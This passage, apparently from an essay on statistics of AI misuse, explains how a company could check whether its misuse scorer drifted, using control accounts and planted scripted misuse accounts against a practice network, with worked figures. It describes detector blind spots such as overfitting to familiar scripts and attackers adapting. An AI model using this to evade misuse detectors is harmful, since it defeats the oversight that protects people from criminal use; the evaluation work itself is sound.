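Current users who aren't attackers can fill part of that gap. Professional security testers, for instance, make many of the same requests as criminals but with permission. If the company runs 200 of their accounts through its scorer in each half and the medium-or-higher share rises from 20% to 29%, it should suspect the scorer, since criminals didn't cause that rise.

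The suspicion could be mistaken, because professionals also get better models and may take on more ambitious work. The company could reduce this problem by comparing only professionals who used the same model for the same kind of task in both halves. It shouldn't simply subtract the 9 points from the rise among attackers, because the two groups may lie at different distances from the cut-off.

An unchanged control is reassuring only if the suspected error would have changed it. Accounts that ask for cooking recipes might score 3 out of 100 in one half and 6 in the next, but the share of them rated medium or higher would be zero both times. The company should therefore compare average scores for such accounts, or choose controls whose scores start near the cut-off.

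Anthropic might find another control among its existing accounts. Some attackers want only simple things, such as a phishing email, and a stronger model helps them little. If their scores rose as much as those of attackers working inside networks, stronger models would be a poor explanation for the rise.

A company can also test its detectors by planting accounts. Its staff would write scripts for serious and minor misuse, run them through ordinary-looking accounts against a sealed practice network, and see which accounts the detectors caught. The scripts and the model version would stay the same in both halves, so any change in the results would come from the company's own systems.

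Suppose the staff plant 100 serious and 100 minor accounts in each half. The detectors catch 40 of each in the early half, then 60 serious and 40 minor accounts in the late half. The catch ratio rises from 1 to 1.5. By the selection formula, an increase of that size would leave 12.5 of Anthropic's 22.6 points unexplained by detection.

With only 100 accounts of each kind, the true increase in the ratio could be anything from none to about 2.3 times. Scripts can run thousands of planted accounts cheaply, which would narrow the range. The scripts would have to vary, though, because a detector could learn to recognise a familiar script without getting better at catching criminals. Real attackers will also change their methods when they see a new safeguard, which a fixed script will not do.
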